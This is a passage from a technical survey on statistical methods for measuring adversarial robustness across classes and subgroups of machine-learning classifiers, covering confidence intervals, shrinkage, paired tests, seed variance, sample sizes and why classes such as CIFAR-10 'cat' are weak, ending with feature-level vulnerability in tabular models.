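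One way to declare groups safe is to construct intervals meant to hold for all groups at once. This method resamples the test data many times, records the largest scaled error across the groups in each resample, and sets the interval widths from the distribution of those errors. In simulations with a 90% target, all the intervals held at once in 82% to 84% of trials with 100 data points and in 88% to 91% with 1,600.

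This method accounts for overlap between groups, which Bonferroni does not, so it is most useful for crossed attributes, where "women", "old people" and "old women" share many images. For separate classes, it offers little advantage over Bonferroni.

### Borrowing information from other segments

Some segments are too small for any of these tests. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a medical test set with 5,000 patients, including 620 women over 80, only six of whom are Hispanic.

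One remedy is shrinkage, which moves each estimate towards the average, and moves noisy estimates furthest. A simple version is

$$\tilde{R}_k = w_k \hat{R}_k + (1 - w_k)\bar{R}, \qquad w_k = \frac{V}{V + \sigma_k^2}$$

Suppose the true results have a standard deviation of 10 points around a mean of 50%. If a class measures 20% with a standard error of 7.1 points, that measurement gets a weight of two thirds and the new estimate is 30%. With a standard error of 1.6 points, the new estimate is 20.7%.

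Herlihy and colleagues use a regression instead of a single average. Their estimate for a small group draws on groups that share one of its attributes, such as other women or other people over 80. The regression also has a term for each full combination of attributes, so the estimate can still reflect a group's own data when that group differs from similar ones. They found this considerably more accurate than estimating each group separately, especially for small groups. *SureMap* (2024), which describes a similar method, also reports its largest gains on groups with little data. Giving every group the overall average worked best only when data were extremely scarce.

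Shrinkage lowers the average error but biases estimates towards typical values, which can hide the unusual weaknesses a tester is looking for. If a segment of ten images is weak for a reason that no related segment shares, its estimate will probably look unremarkable, so the tester should report the raw counts too. Shrinkage also can't settle which ImageNet class is weakest, because it doesn't change the order of the classes when they all have the same weight.

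### Measuring again on other images

Splitting the data, as recommended earlier for discovered groups, also removes the bias from picking the lowest-scoring of many fixed classes. Cherian and Candès combine this split with false discovery control when there are too many groups to test one by one. The tester uses one half of the data to find a short list of interpretable groups, for example with a decision tree, then applies the false discovery procedure to those groups in the other half.

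After a split, an ImageNet class would have only 25 images left for the check, and the standard error would be 10 points at 50% robust accuracy. Collecting new images for the suspected classes is usually better, but they need to be similar to the old ones. If the new images are harder to classify, every suspected class will look weak.

### Comparing two models on one segment

When a tester attacks two models on the same images, it is wasteful to compare their robust accuracies as if they came from separate samples. Many images are easy or hard for both models and say nothing about which is better. McNemar's test uses only the images on which the models differ. If $b$ images survive the attack on model A alone and $c$ survive on model B alone, the test statistic is

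$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b - c)^2}{b + c}$$

For small counts, the tester can calculate the exact probability of a split at least as uneven as $b$ to $c$, assuming each case is equally likely to fall on either side.

Suppose model A has a robust accuracy of 40% on a class of 100 images and model B has 50%. Treating the two results as separate samples gives a p-value of about 0.15. If only A classifies 5 of the images correctly under attack and only B classifies another 15 correctly, the exact paired test gives 0.04. If those counts are 20 and 30, it gives 0.20. The published accuracies would be the same in both cases, so the tester needs to keep the result for every image.

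McNemar's test can't compare two classes within one model because it requires paired observations, and an image of a cat has no natural match among images of trucks. A tester who picks the class with the largest improvement still needs to correct for having examined the other classes.

### Training seeds and attack restarts

Everything so far concerns one trained model. A claim about a training method, such as that it leaves the "cat" class weak, also has to hold across models trained with different random seeds.

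In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks on MNIST that differed only in their seeds. Clean accuracy averaged 99.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.06 points. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.007, the share of inputs certified as robust averaged 54%, with a standard deviation of 29 points. Testing each model on only 100 inputs adds a sampling error of at most 5 points, so most of that variation must come from the models.

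The variation is so large partly because they measured it where the average certified share drops steeply, from 82% at a budget of 0.006 to 22% at 0.008. In that range, a difference of 29 points corresponds to a change of only about 0.001 in the budget.

The networks were also trained without any defence, and adversarial training may give more consistent results from run to run. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) reports five runs on a version of CIFAR-100 in which some classes have far fewer training images than others. Robust accuracy under PGD averaged 22.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points. For what appear to be the rarest classes, it averaged 17.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. Both figures are averages over many classes, so a single class could vary much more.

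Results may vary more in weak segments than in others. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023), which doesn't involve attacks, found that the order of the training data had the largest effect on differences between groups. It attributed this to the models' greater uncertainty about groups that were rare in the data.

Choosing the seed with the best result is risky when the test is small. Le and Cao split their 100 inputs in half and checked whether models that did well on one half also did well on the other. The correlation between the halves was at least 0.97 on MNIST, but as low as 0.31 on images of the surface of Mars, where the seeds usually differed by only 5 or 6 points.

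Random restarts of the attack also make results vary, but the tester should handle this variation differently. Suppose an attack from a random start succeeds half the time on each of 10 images in a class of 50. Robust accuracy will then vary between single runs with a standard deviation of about 3 points. The tester should count an image as robust only if it survives every run, because an attacker can try again. Averaging the runs would count those 10 images as half robust. Under the stricter rule, each has only a 3% chance of being counted as robust after five runs.

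### When no attack succeeds

If an attack fails on all $n$ inputs in a segment, its true success rate may still be above zero. The largest rate $p$ that is compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which gives approximately

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If an attack never succeeds on n inputs, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence bound on its true success rate at about 3/n. With 50 images, the true rate could be as high as 6%. For a hazard category with 30 language-model prompts, it could be as high as 10%. To show that the rate is below 1%, the tester needs about 300 inputs with no successes, and even then the result applies only to the attack that was used.

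The same reasoning works in reverse for segments where nothing survives, and it supports part of the ImageNet result. Two of Shah and colleagues' models each had one class whose score rounded to 0.000. The average over that class's 50 images was therefore below 0.0005, and since scores can't be negative, no image scored above 0.025. Even after a Bonferroni correction for 1,000 classes, at most 18% of all images in the class could score higher than that. The class's true score is then at most about 0.25, below both models' averages of 0.28 and 0.36. These two classes seem weaker than average, although others may be just as weak.

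### How many inputs a test needs

To detect a difference $\Delta$ between two segments chosen in advance, the tester needs approximately

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2 \left[R_1(1-R_1) + R_2(1-R_2)\right]}{\Delta^2}$$

inputs in each. For robust accuracies of 50% and 40%, a two-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the calculation is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.25 + 0.24)}{0.10^2} \approx 385$$

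Detecting a 5-point gap takes about four times as many test images per class as detecting a 10-point gap. If the tester compares all 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes with a Bonferroni correction, the number needed to detect a 10-point gap rises to about 825 per class. The CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 per class, which is still enough.

ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, too few to reliably detect a class with 40% robust accuracy when the 1,000 classes average 50%. A one-sided test with a Bonferroni correction would need about 556 images per class. With 50, the chance of detecting the weak class is below 1%.

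Testing in two stages requires far fewer images. The tester could attack the existing images, pick the 20 classes with the lowest robust accuracy and collect about 330 new images for each, or 6,600 in total instead of 556,000. A class with a true robust accuracy of 20% would almost always make the list, but one with 40% would do so only about a quarter of the time. This approach is therefore good for finding severe weaknesses but will miss many moderate ones.

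## Finding out why a class is weak

Once a tester confirms that a class is weak, the developer needs to know why, because different causes need different fixes. The class may resemble another one, or adversarial training may have favoured other classes. The model may get many of the class's images wrong even without an attack, or the test labels may be wrong. If the segment is a group of people or a type of camera, it may contain more images from the weak classes.

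Several of these explanations can be true at once. For example, cats and dogs look alike, which also lowers clean accuracy on both classes. But a tester can check each explanation separately.

| Possible cause | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Errors without an attack | Compare attack success rates as well as robust accuracies | The class's success rate is close to the others' |
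| A similar class | Remove the similar class, retrain and attack again | Robust accuracy rises much more than after removing a dissimilar class |
| Adversarial training | Train the same network with and without it, using several seeds, and compare clean accuracy by class | The gap between classes is wider with it |
| Label errors | Have people relabel a random sample of images | The gap shrinks with the corrected labels |
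| Mix of inputs | Recalculate each segment's result with the same mix of classes | The gap shrinks or disappears |

### Errors without an attack

In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained the same type of network on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training, then attacked both versions with PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The ordinarily trained network misclassified every attacked image. The table shows the two easiest and two hardest classes, with the paper's error rates converted to accuracies.

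| Class | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training | Attack success rate, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile | 98.2% | 93.9% | 65.7% | 30% |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 59.2% | 37% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 33.6% | 54% |
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 17.3% | 73% |

To separate ordinary mistakes from the effect of the attack, Xu and colleagues split the robust error of each class $k$ into two parts:

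$$E_{\text{rob}}(k) = E_{\text{nat}}(k) + E_{\text{bndy}}(k)$$

The natural error $E_{\text{nat}}$ is the share of images the model gets wrong without an attack. The boundary error $E_{\text{bndy}}$ is the share it gets right until the attack changes the answer. The two errors sum to 34.8 + 47.9 = 82.7% for cats and 6.1 + 28.2 = 34.3% for automobiles. The difference in natural error accounts for 28.7 points of the 48.4-point gap between the two classes.

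Clean errors matter less than they appear to, because an attacker could still overturn many of the answers that better ordinary training would correct. Raising clean accuracy on cats from 65.2% to 93.9% would bring robust accuracy to only about 25% if the attack still succeeded on 73% of the correctly classified images. Cutting that success rate to 30% would bring robust accuracy to 46%, even with clean accuracy unchanged. The main problem with cats is how easily the attack changes a correct answer.

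The four classes rank in the same order by clean accuracy under ordinary training as they do by robust accuracy. This fits Ahn's conclusion from experiments on CIFAR-100 that differences between classes come mainly from how hard each class is to learn from clean images, and that adversarial training magnifies these differences. It doesn't explain why some classes are harder to learn.

### Similarity to another class

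If a class were weak because of a quirk of one network, other networks would probably have different weak classes. Benz and colleagues tested this on six datasets, with architectures ranging from LeNet, a small early network, to the much larger Wide-ResNet and ResNeXt. For each network, they calculated how far the clean accuracy of each class was from the average, $d_k = C_k - \bar{C}$. They then compared the profiles of two networks by their cosine similarity:

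$$\cos(d, d') = \frac{\sum_k d_k\, d'_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k d_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k d_k'^2}}$$

This is 1 if both networks find the same classes hard in the same proportions, and about 0 if the profiles are unrelated.

| Networks compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Two architectures on MNIST | 0.64 |
| Architectures on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 0.84 on average |
| Architectures on CIFAR-10 | above 0.93 |
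| Architectures on CIFAR-100 | above 0.83 |
| Architectures on ImageNet | above 0.88 |
| Different optimisers and training settings on CIFAR-10 | above 0.97 |
| Five adversarially trained networks on ImageNet | above 0.92 |

All of these figures measure clean accuracy, even for the adversarially trained networks. Tian and colleagues provide better evidence about accuracy under attack. They tested four adversarial training methods against five attacks on CIFAR-10, and in all 20 combinations "automobile" was the most robust class and "cat" the least.

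The agreement suggests that the cause lies mostly in the data. However, the networks were tested on the same images, so a few unusual images or wrong labels could also have produced some of the agreement. The weakest class also depends on the kind of change. Benz and colleagues compared attacks with natural corruptions on CIFAR-10 and found that "cat" was weakest under attack, while "dog" was weakest under most of the corruptions, such as frost.

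The gap between the best and worst class also depends on the attack. Tian and colleagues found that PGD often fails on images near the decision boundary, where the model's confidence is spread over several classes, so they rescaled the scores PGD uses. On a model trained with MART, the rescaled attack, Temperature-PGD, lowered accuracy on cats from 35.4% to 26.3%, but on automobiles only from 78.0% to 77.1%. This widened the gap from 42.6 to 50.8 points. On a model with standard adversarial training, the gap widened by only half a point.

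#### Confusion matrices

A confusion matrix shows which wrong answers the model gives. The entry $M_{jk}$ is the number of images of class $j$ that the model assigns to class $k$, so dividing $M_{jj}$ by the total of row $j$ gives the model's accuracy on class $j$. A tester can make one matrix for clean images and another for attacked ones.

Tian and colleagues published the "cat" row of the confusion matrix for a model trained with TRADES. Of 1,000 attacked cat images, the model classified 262 correctly. It labelled 254 as dogs, 139 as frogs, 113 as deer, 82 as birds, 53 as horses and 97 as one of the four vehicle classes. The other five animals account for 87% of the errors, compared with 86% on clean images, so the attack produced many more errors but of much the same kind.

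The pattern was similar on all six their datasets. On SVHN, attacks often turned a 6 into an 8 or the reverse. On STL-10, another set of photographs, they almost never turned a dog into a truck. Benz and colleagues found the same pattern on clean images from CIFAR-100, where the model confused classes in the "people" group with one another much more often than with reptiles.

A confusion matrix from an untargeted attack records only one wrong answer per image. If the attack makes the model classify a cat as a dog, the matrix doesn't show whether the attack could also have made it answer "frog". If so, removing "dog" might achieve little, because the attacker would switch to "frog".

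#### Removing the similar class

Tian and colleagues tested this by removing one class from the training data and retraining the network. The attack had originally made the network misclassify 200 cat images as dogs. After retraining without "dog", 119 of those images withstood the attack. If no other cats became vulnerable, this would raise the robust accuracy of "cat" by about 12 points.

This is good evidence that similarity matters, but 119 probably overestimates its effect. Some images near the boundary would withstand an attack on any retrained network, just because the random seed had changed. A tester should therefore also retrain once with all ten classes and once without a dissimilar class such as "truck", and count how many of the same 200 images become robust each time.

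In *DAFA*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) changed more of the classes at once. They trained one network on cats and four other animals, and another on cats and four kinds of vehicle. "Cat" had the lowest robust accuracy of the five classes in the first network and the highest in the second, although the cat images were the same. They also paired "bird" with "deer", "horse" and "truck" in turn. The further the other class was from "bird", the better the network did on birds, and the smaller the gap between its performance on the two classes.

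On the full CIFAR-10 dataset, Lee and colleagues found that classes with a greater average distance from the others had higher robust accuracy. This correlation is weaker evidence than the retraining, because they measured distance inside the trained network. A network that confuses cats with dogs will tend to place them close together, whatever the reason for the confusion.

Similar backgrounds can also make classes easier to confuse. Tian and colleagues gave the MNIST digits coloured backgrounds, with some digits sharing a colour. After adversarial training, attacks made the model confuse digits with the same background, though the colours barely affected accuracy under ordinary training. They also replaced the backgrounds of all 1,000 CIFAR-10 cat images with white. Robust accuracy rose from 26.2% to 40.3%, while clean accuracy rose from 71.0% to 74.2%. Under attack, the number of cats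 labelled as dogs fell from 254 to 136, but the number labelled as airplanes rose from 34 to 76.

### Which classes absorb the errors

The columns of a confusion matrix show which classes the model chooses when it is wrong. Medi, Grabinski and Keuper (2024), in *Towards Class-wise Robustness Analysis*, measure this with the Class False Positive Score, the share of all errors that end up in class $k$:

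$$\mathrm{CFPS}(k) = \frac{\sum_{j \neq k} M_{jk}}{\sum_{j} \sum_{l \neq j} M_{jl}}$$

With ten classes, the score is 0.1 for each if the errors are spread evenly.

Under PGD attacks with a budget of 8/255, robust CIFAR-10 models had the lowest accuracy on "deer", but their wrong predictions were most often "cat". In a separate test with a budget of 2/255, targeted attacks succeeded more often when the target was "cat" than when it was "deer".

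The two results matter to different attackers. One who wants the model to miss a deer benefits from the low robust accuracy of "deer", while one who wants it to classify another image as a cat benefits from how readily it predicts "cat". The second attacker is like the intruder who needs a face-recognition system to misidentify them as an employee.

A class can also look robust because the model predicts it too often. A model that labels every attacked image as a cat has 100% robust accuracy on cats and 0% on everything else. Benz and colleagues saw a milder version of this with random noise, which reduced average accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 41.6%. Accuracy on frogs stayed very high, but the model also labelled many other noisy images as frogs. Overprediction may partly explain why "cat" was not the weakest class in Medi and colleagues' results, although it was in most other studies, including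 Shah and colleagues' certified scores.

Medi and colleagues suggest that images from other classes are often misclassified as "cat" because cat images vary so much that other images can easily cross the class's decision boundaries. They did not test this explanation. Lee and colleagues found no correlation between the variance within a class and its robust accuracy, but variance could still affect how many images are misclassified as that class.

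### Label errors

Wrong test labels limit a good model's measured accuracy. If 10 of the 50 images in an ImageNet class are mislabelled and the model predicts the true class for all 10, those predictions count as errors, so its robust accuracy can't exceed 80%. If the model still classifies 16 of the other 40 images correctly under attack, its measured robust accuracy is 32%, compared with 40% on the correctly labelled images.

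In this example, the wrong labels lower clean accuracy but don't affect the attack success rate, because the mislabelled images count as errors before the attack begins. A class with low clean accuracy and a normal attack success rate is therefore a good candidate for relabelling. Wrong labels in the training data are harder to detect this way, because the model may have learned those mistakes.

The people who check the labels shouldn't see the model's answers. They should check a random sample of images from every class, at the same rate, because correcting only the images the model got wrong would raise the score of almost any class. When a label changes, the tester has to rerun the attack on that image, because the original attack was designed to move the model away from the old label.

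### Whether adversarial training causes the gap

In the CIFAR-10 results of Xu and colleagues, clean accuracy on automobiles and cats differed by 9.5 points after ordinary training and 28.7 points after adversarial training. The same comparison isn't informative for robust accuracy, because the ordinarily trained network scored 0% on every class. Adversarial training raised robust accuracy on all four classes in the table, but by 65.7 points for automobiles and only 17.3 for cats.

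Tian and colleagues report a similar increase on all six of their datasets. On CIFAR-10, the gap between the best and worst class was 10.8 points in clean accuracy with ordinary training and 52.8 points in robust accuracy with adversarial training. Because the two gaps use different measures, the increase includes the effect of the attack as well as the training method.

#### Two classes with different spreads

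Adversarial training usually lowers average clean accuracy, and the wider gap might be just a side effect of that. To find out, Xu and colleagues analysed a problem simple enough to solve exactly. It has two equally common classes, and each input has $d$ features. In the easy class, every feature is normally distributed around $-\eta$ with standard deviation $\sigma$. In the hard class, it is distributed around $\eta$ with standard deviation $\rho\sigma$, where $\rho > 1$. The best linear classifier adds up the features and a constant $b$, and answers "hard" if the total is positive. For ordinary training, $b = g(\eta)$, where

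$$g(\eta) = \frac{\rho^2+1}{\rho^2-1}\,d\eta - \rho\sqrt{\frac{4d^2\eta^2}{(\rho^2-1)^2} + d\sigma^2 q}, \qquad q = \frac{2\ln\rho}{\rho^2-1}$$

An ℓ∞ attacker does the most damage by moving every feature by ε towards the other class. Training against this attack is the same as training on two classes whose centres are ε closer to zero, so $b$ becomes $g(\eta - \epsilon)$. Since $g$ is increasing, $b$ falls and the boundary moves towards the hard class. The easy class is more tightly packed, so a small shift in the boundary gains more correct classifications there than it loses in the hard class.

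With $\Phi$ as the cumulative normal distribution and $B = \frac{2\sqrt{d}(\eta-\epsilon)}{(\rho^2-1)\sigma}$, the clean errors after adversarial training are

$$E_{\text{easy}} = \Phi\left(B - \rho\sqrt{B^2+q} - \frac{\sqrt{d}\,\epsilon}{\sigma}\right)$$

$$E_{\text{hard}} = \Phi\left(-\rho B + \sqrt{B^2+q} - \frac{\sqrt{d}\,\epsilon}{\rho\sigma}\right)$$

Setting ε to zero gives the errors after ordinary training. Leaving out only the last term in each formula gives the robust errors of the adversarially trained classifier.

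Suppose there is one feature, with $\eta = 2$, $\sigma = 1$, $\rho = 2$ and $\epsilon = 1$. Adversarial training moves the boundary from −0.34 to 0.24.

| | Easy class | Hard class | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, ordinary training | 95.2% | 87.9% | 91.5% |
| Clean accuracy, adversarial training | 98.7% | 81.1% | 89.9% |
| Robust accuracy, ordinary training | 74.5% | 74.9% | 74.7% |
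| Robust accuracy, adversarial training | 89.2% | 64.8% | 77.0% |

The gap in clean accuracy grows from about 7 points to nearly 18, although the average falls by less than 2. Lower average accuracy therefore can't be the whole explanation. Adversarial training also makes the hard class 10 points less robust, while making the easy class about 15 points more robust.

On CIFAR-10, by contrast, even cats became more robust. A major benefit of adversarial training is that a network can learn to rely on features that are harder to attack. The two-class problem leaves this out, because both classifiers give every feature the same weight and differ only in where the boundary lies. The example shows how adversarial training can favour one class, but it can't be used to predict whether a weak class in a real network will end up better or worse off.

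The effect disappears if the two classes have the same spread. The best boundary is then at zero by symmetry, with or without an attacker, and both classes have the same error. The effect also weakens as the classes move apart, which Lee and colleagues prove for a similar problem. In the example, raising $\eta$ from 2 to 3 reduces the gap in robust accuracy after adversarial training from 24 points to 7.

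#### Larger training budgets

If adversarial training causes part of the gap, more of it might widen the gap. Ma, Wang and Liu (2022), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness*, trained CIFAR-10 networks with budgets from 4/255 to 16/255 and attacked each with a budget of 16/255. The table shows the smallest and largest training budgets for two networks. The standard deviations are the square roots of the variances in the paper, and NSD is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

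| Network and attack | Training budget | Mean robust accuracy | SD across classes | NSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, one-step attack | 4/255 | 29.0% | 13.8 points | 0.47 |
| | 16/255 | 42.9% | 18.8 points | 0.44 |
| ResNet-18, PGD | 4/255 | 3.5% | 3.2 points | 0.89 |
| | 16/255 | 22.5% | 11.3 points | 0.50 |
| ResNet-50, one-step attack | 4/255 | 28.9% | 11.1 points | 0.39 |
| | 16/255 | 41.3% | 19.7 points | 0.48 |
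| ResNet-50, PGD | 4/255 | 3.3% | 2.6 points | 0.79 |
| | 16/255 | 23.9% | 12.4 points | 0.52 |

The absolute spread grew in every case, and Ma and colleagues conclude that average robustness trades off against fairness. But the relative spread fell in three of the four comparisons, because the mean grew faster than the standard deviation. The increase in absolute spread under PGD is little evidence of harm to weak classes, since almost no inputs survived the attack when the training budget was 4/255.

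The individual classes are more informative, because they show that the weak classes got worse. Under the one-step attack on ResNet-50, robust accuracy fell from 12.0% to 7.8% for cats and from 17.5% to 13.7% for deer, but rose from 34.2% to 62.4% for ships and from 39.9% to 51.4% for horses. This result would be more convincing with a stronger attack, because PGD lowered the same network's average from 41.3% to 23.9%.

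*CFA* (2023) also reports that strong attacks during training can harm classes with low clean accuracy, and that the robustness of the worst class varies a lot from one pass through the training data to the next. A tester who compares two training budgets should therefore check several saved versions of each network, because a difference between single versions may depend on when training stopped.

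#### Unequal class sizes and heavy tails

Ma and colleagues also prove, for a two-class problem, that the spread in robust accuracy grows with the training budget. Another of their theorems states that adversarial training produces a larger spread than ordinary training even when both classes have the same variance. This second result seems to depend on unequal class sizes, which would make it consistent with the symmetry argument above. Their formula contains a constant that they assume is positive, but symmetry requires it to be zero when the classes are equally common.

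*Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the proof of that theorem is missing a step and uses an inequality that is false for small budgets. These errors don't affect the experiments, but the theorem can't be relied on to support them.

Hu and colleagues analysed the effect of unequal class sizes, but only on clean accuracy. If two normally distributed classes have the same spread and are equally common, training for robustness generally lowers accuracy, but by the same amount on both. If one class is more common than the other, the accuracy gap between them is wider for the robust classifier than for the ordinary one.

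In one of their examples, each input has four strong features, with an average of $\eta = 1$ in one class and −1 in the other, and 48 weak ones, with averages of 0.5 and −0.5. The budget is ε = 0.75, so an attacker can reverse the weak features on average, and the robust classifier ignores them. Its clean error on the rarer class is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\ln r}{2\sqrt{m}\,(\eta-\epsilon)} - \sqrt{m}\,\eta\right)$$

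where $m = 4$ is the number of strong features. If one class is about 7.4 times as common as the other, so that $\ln r = 2$, this gives $\Phi(2 - 2) = 50\%$. The error on the common class, and both errors of the ordinary classifier, are below 0.1%.

The result changes when Hu and colleagues replace the normal distribution with the Cauchy distribution, which produces many more extreme values. When one class is common enough, both the ordinary and the robust classifier assign every input to it, so the gap is 100 points for both. If the class centers differ by no more than the distribution's scale in each feature, this happens once one class is six times as common as the other. When the classes are far enough apart, training for robustness makes the gap smaller.

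Their experiments used class ratios of 1, 2, 5 and 10. Adversarial training widened the gap in clean accuracy whenever the classes were unequal in size. On MNIST and on artificial normally distributed data, the gap widened more as the ratio increased. On cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, it hardly widened at ratios of 5 and 10, because the ordinary classifier already got nearly every image of the rarer class wrong.

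The best-supported explanation for why the cat class is weak on the standard CIFAR-10 dataset is that cats resemble other animals and adversarial training magnifies the resulting difference between classes. Xu and colleagues, with Fair Robust Learning, and Lee and colleagues therefore tried to narrow the gap by changing the training method. Class size can't explain the weakness, because every class in the dataset has the same number of images, but it could matter a good deal for face datasets and medical images, where some groups are rare.

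### A different mix of inputs

When segments are groups instead of classes, they can differ in robust accuracy even if the model treats every group identically. Suppose that robust accuracy is 70% on class A and 30% on class B, whoever is in the picture. In group 1, 80% of the images belong to class A, and in group 2 only 20% do. Their robust accuracies are

$$0.8 \times 70 + 0.2 \times 30 = 62\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.2 \times 70 + 0.8 \times 30 = 38\%$$

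The 24-point gap comes entirely from the mix of classes. Making class B more robust would narrow it, but adding training images of people in group 2 might not.

Standardization removes the effect by applying the same class weights $w_k$ to every group. If $R_{gk}$ is the robust accuracy of group $g$ on class $k$, the standardized figure is

$$R_g^{*} = \sum_k w_k R_{gk}$$

If each class has a weight of one half, both groups score 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 30% = 50%, so the gap is zero.

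Often there is a group effect as well. If $p_{gk}$ is the share of group $g$ that belongs to class $k$, the tester can split the difference between two groups into a part due to the mix and a part due to the model:

$$R_1 - R_2 = \sum_k (p_{1k} - p_{2k})\frac{R_{1k} + R_{2k}}{2} + \sum_k \frac{p_{1k} + p_{2k}}{2}(R_{1k} - R_{2k})$$

Suppose robust accuracy for group 2 is only 60% on class A and 20% on class B. The group's overall robust accuracy then falls to 28%, 34 points below group 1. The first sum is 24 points and the second is 10, so less than a third of the gap reflects a difference in how well the model resists attacks on the two groups.

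This could affect some of the face results described earlier. For example, the age-prediction networks that Nanda and colleagues tested were more robust both for people labelled "asian" and for children under 15. If the photographs of "asian" people include a larger share of children, part of the difference between the racial groups comes from age. Comparing the racial groups within each age range would show whether it does.

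Standardized results are less precise when a class is rare in one of the groups. If $n_{gk}$ is the number of images of class $k$ in group $g$, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\sum_k w_k^2\,\frac{R_{gk}(1-R_{gk})}{n_{gk}}}$$

In the first example, if group 2 has 40 images of class A and 160 of class B, the standard error is 3.2 points when the classes are weighted by the group's own mix and 4.1 points when they are weighted equally. If the group has four images of class A and 196 of class B, the standard error with equal weights rises to 11.6 points. If it has no images of class A, the tester can compare the groups only on class B.

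The choice of weights can also decide which group looks weaker. Suppose group 1 still has 70% on class A and 30% on class B, but group 2 has 60% and 35%. With equal weights, group 1 is ahead by 50% to 47.5%. If class B gets a weight of 80%, group 2 is ahead by 40% to 38%. When the ranking depends on the weights like this, the tester should report the result for each class within each group, and use weights that match the inputs the model will face. The unstandardized figures still matter to an operator, because people in a group whose images mostly belong to a weak class are more exposed to attacks.

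## Finding which input features carry the vulnerability

A tester can also ask which parts of an input an attacker needs to change. These are fields such as income and savings in a loan application, and they include the requested permissions in an Android app. A developer who knows which features an attack depends on can verify them, drop them from the model, or train the model to rely on them less.

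### A budget for each feature

Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a linear model. Its three features are length of credit history, savings and stated income, each with a standard deviation of 1. An applicant who can change feature $i$ by at most $\epsilon_i$ can raise the score by at most $|w_i|\,\epsilon_i$, where $w_i$ is the feature's weight.

| Feature | Weight | Possible damage with equal budgets of 0.5 | Realistic budget | Possible damage with realistic budget |
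|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Savings | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Stated income | 0.3 | 0.15 | 1.0 | 0.30 |

When every feature gets the same perturbation budget, credit history looks like the most vulnerable. Realistic budgets reverse the ranking, because an applicant can write almost any income on a form and can borrow money for a few days to raise their savings balance, but has little influence over a credit bureau's records. Equal budgets make sense for pixels, because someone who can edit an image can change one pixel as easily as another.

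An inaccurate budget can change the ranking. If the applicant could overstate income by 0.8 instead of 1.0, the possible damage would be 0.24, and savings would be the most vulnerable feature. The tester should therefore explain where each budget comes from and try several values for the uncertain ones.

### Three ways to test features

Suppose an applicant's score is 0.5 too low for approval. Under the realistic budgets, no change to a single feature can raise it enough, but changing savings and income together can raise it by 0.55.

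Let $F$ be the set of all features and $v(S)$ the attack success rate when the attacker can change only the features in $S$. The tester can attack one feature at a time and report $v(\{i\})$, or attack all features except one and report how far the success rate falls, $v(F) - v(F \setminus \{i\})$. A third option is to attack all the features together and divide the success among them. The usual method is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory:

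$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right]$$

This is the increase in the success rate when the attacker gains access to feature $i$, averaged over all the orders in which the attacker could gain access to the features. The table gives the results for two applicants, in the order credit history, savings, income. A success counts as 1.

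| Procedure | Score 0.5 too low | Score 0.2 too low |
|---|---|---|
| One feature at a time | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1 |
| All features except one (fall in success) | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Shapley value | 0, ½, ½ | 0, ½, ½ |

Attacking one feature at a time finds features that are enough for an attack by themselves, but it misses the first applicant's attack. Attacking all features except one finds the features an attack needs, which the bank needs to know before deciding whether to verify a field. But it misses features that can substitute for each other. The second applicant can use either savings or income, so verifying only one of them wouldn't stop the attack.

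The Shapley values are the same for both applicants, although the bank can stop the first by verifying one field and must verify two to stop the second. The difference appears in how the features interact, which *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2020) measures for pairs by subtracting what each feature contributes without the other from their joint contribution. For savings and income, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 for the first applicant and 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for the second. A positive value means the features depend on each other, and a negative value means they can replace each other.

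In this example, the features interact only because the bank applies a threshold to the score. If the tester recorded changes in the score instead of the decision, the separate effects would add up. In some models, the features interact in the score itself. Suppose a score contains the term $2x_1x_2$ and both features start at zero. Raising either one alone doesn't change the term, but raising both by 0.5 increases it by 0.5. Decision trees often behave similarly, because a rule may require two conditions at once.

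Testing every combination is rarely practical. A model with 28 features has 378 pairs and more than 268 million subsets, so testers usually estimate Shapley values from a random sample of feature orderings. For images, *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) divides each pixel's change into small equal parts and approximates the contribution of one part.

Undoing parts of one successful perturbation takes less compute than running the attack again, and it shows how that attack worked. But it can exaggerate how much the attacker needs a feature, because someone who couldn't change savings might have changed income more instead.

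Comparing results across feature sets also helps check the attack. Giving an attacker more features can never lower the true success rate, so if the measured rate falls when the tester adds a feature, the search has missed some successful perturbations.

### What tabular data demand

The usual distances, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, don't work well on raw tables. A change of 5 is trivial for income in dollars but large for age in years. In *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*, Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024) point out that these distances are meaningful only if all the features are numeric and share a scale. In *Not All Datasets Are Born Equal*, Mathov, Levy and colleagues (2020) prefer to count the changed features (the ℓ0 distance). This suits an attacker who has to forge a separate document for each field, but it counts a small exaggeration the same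 as an absurd one.

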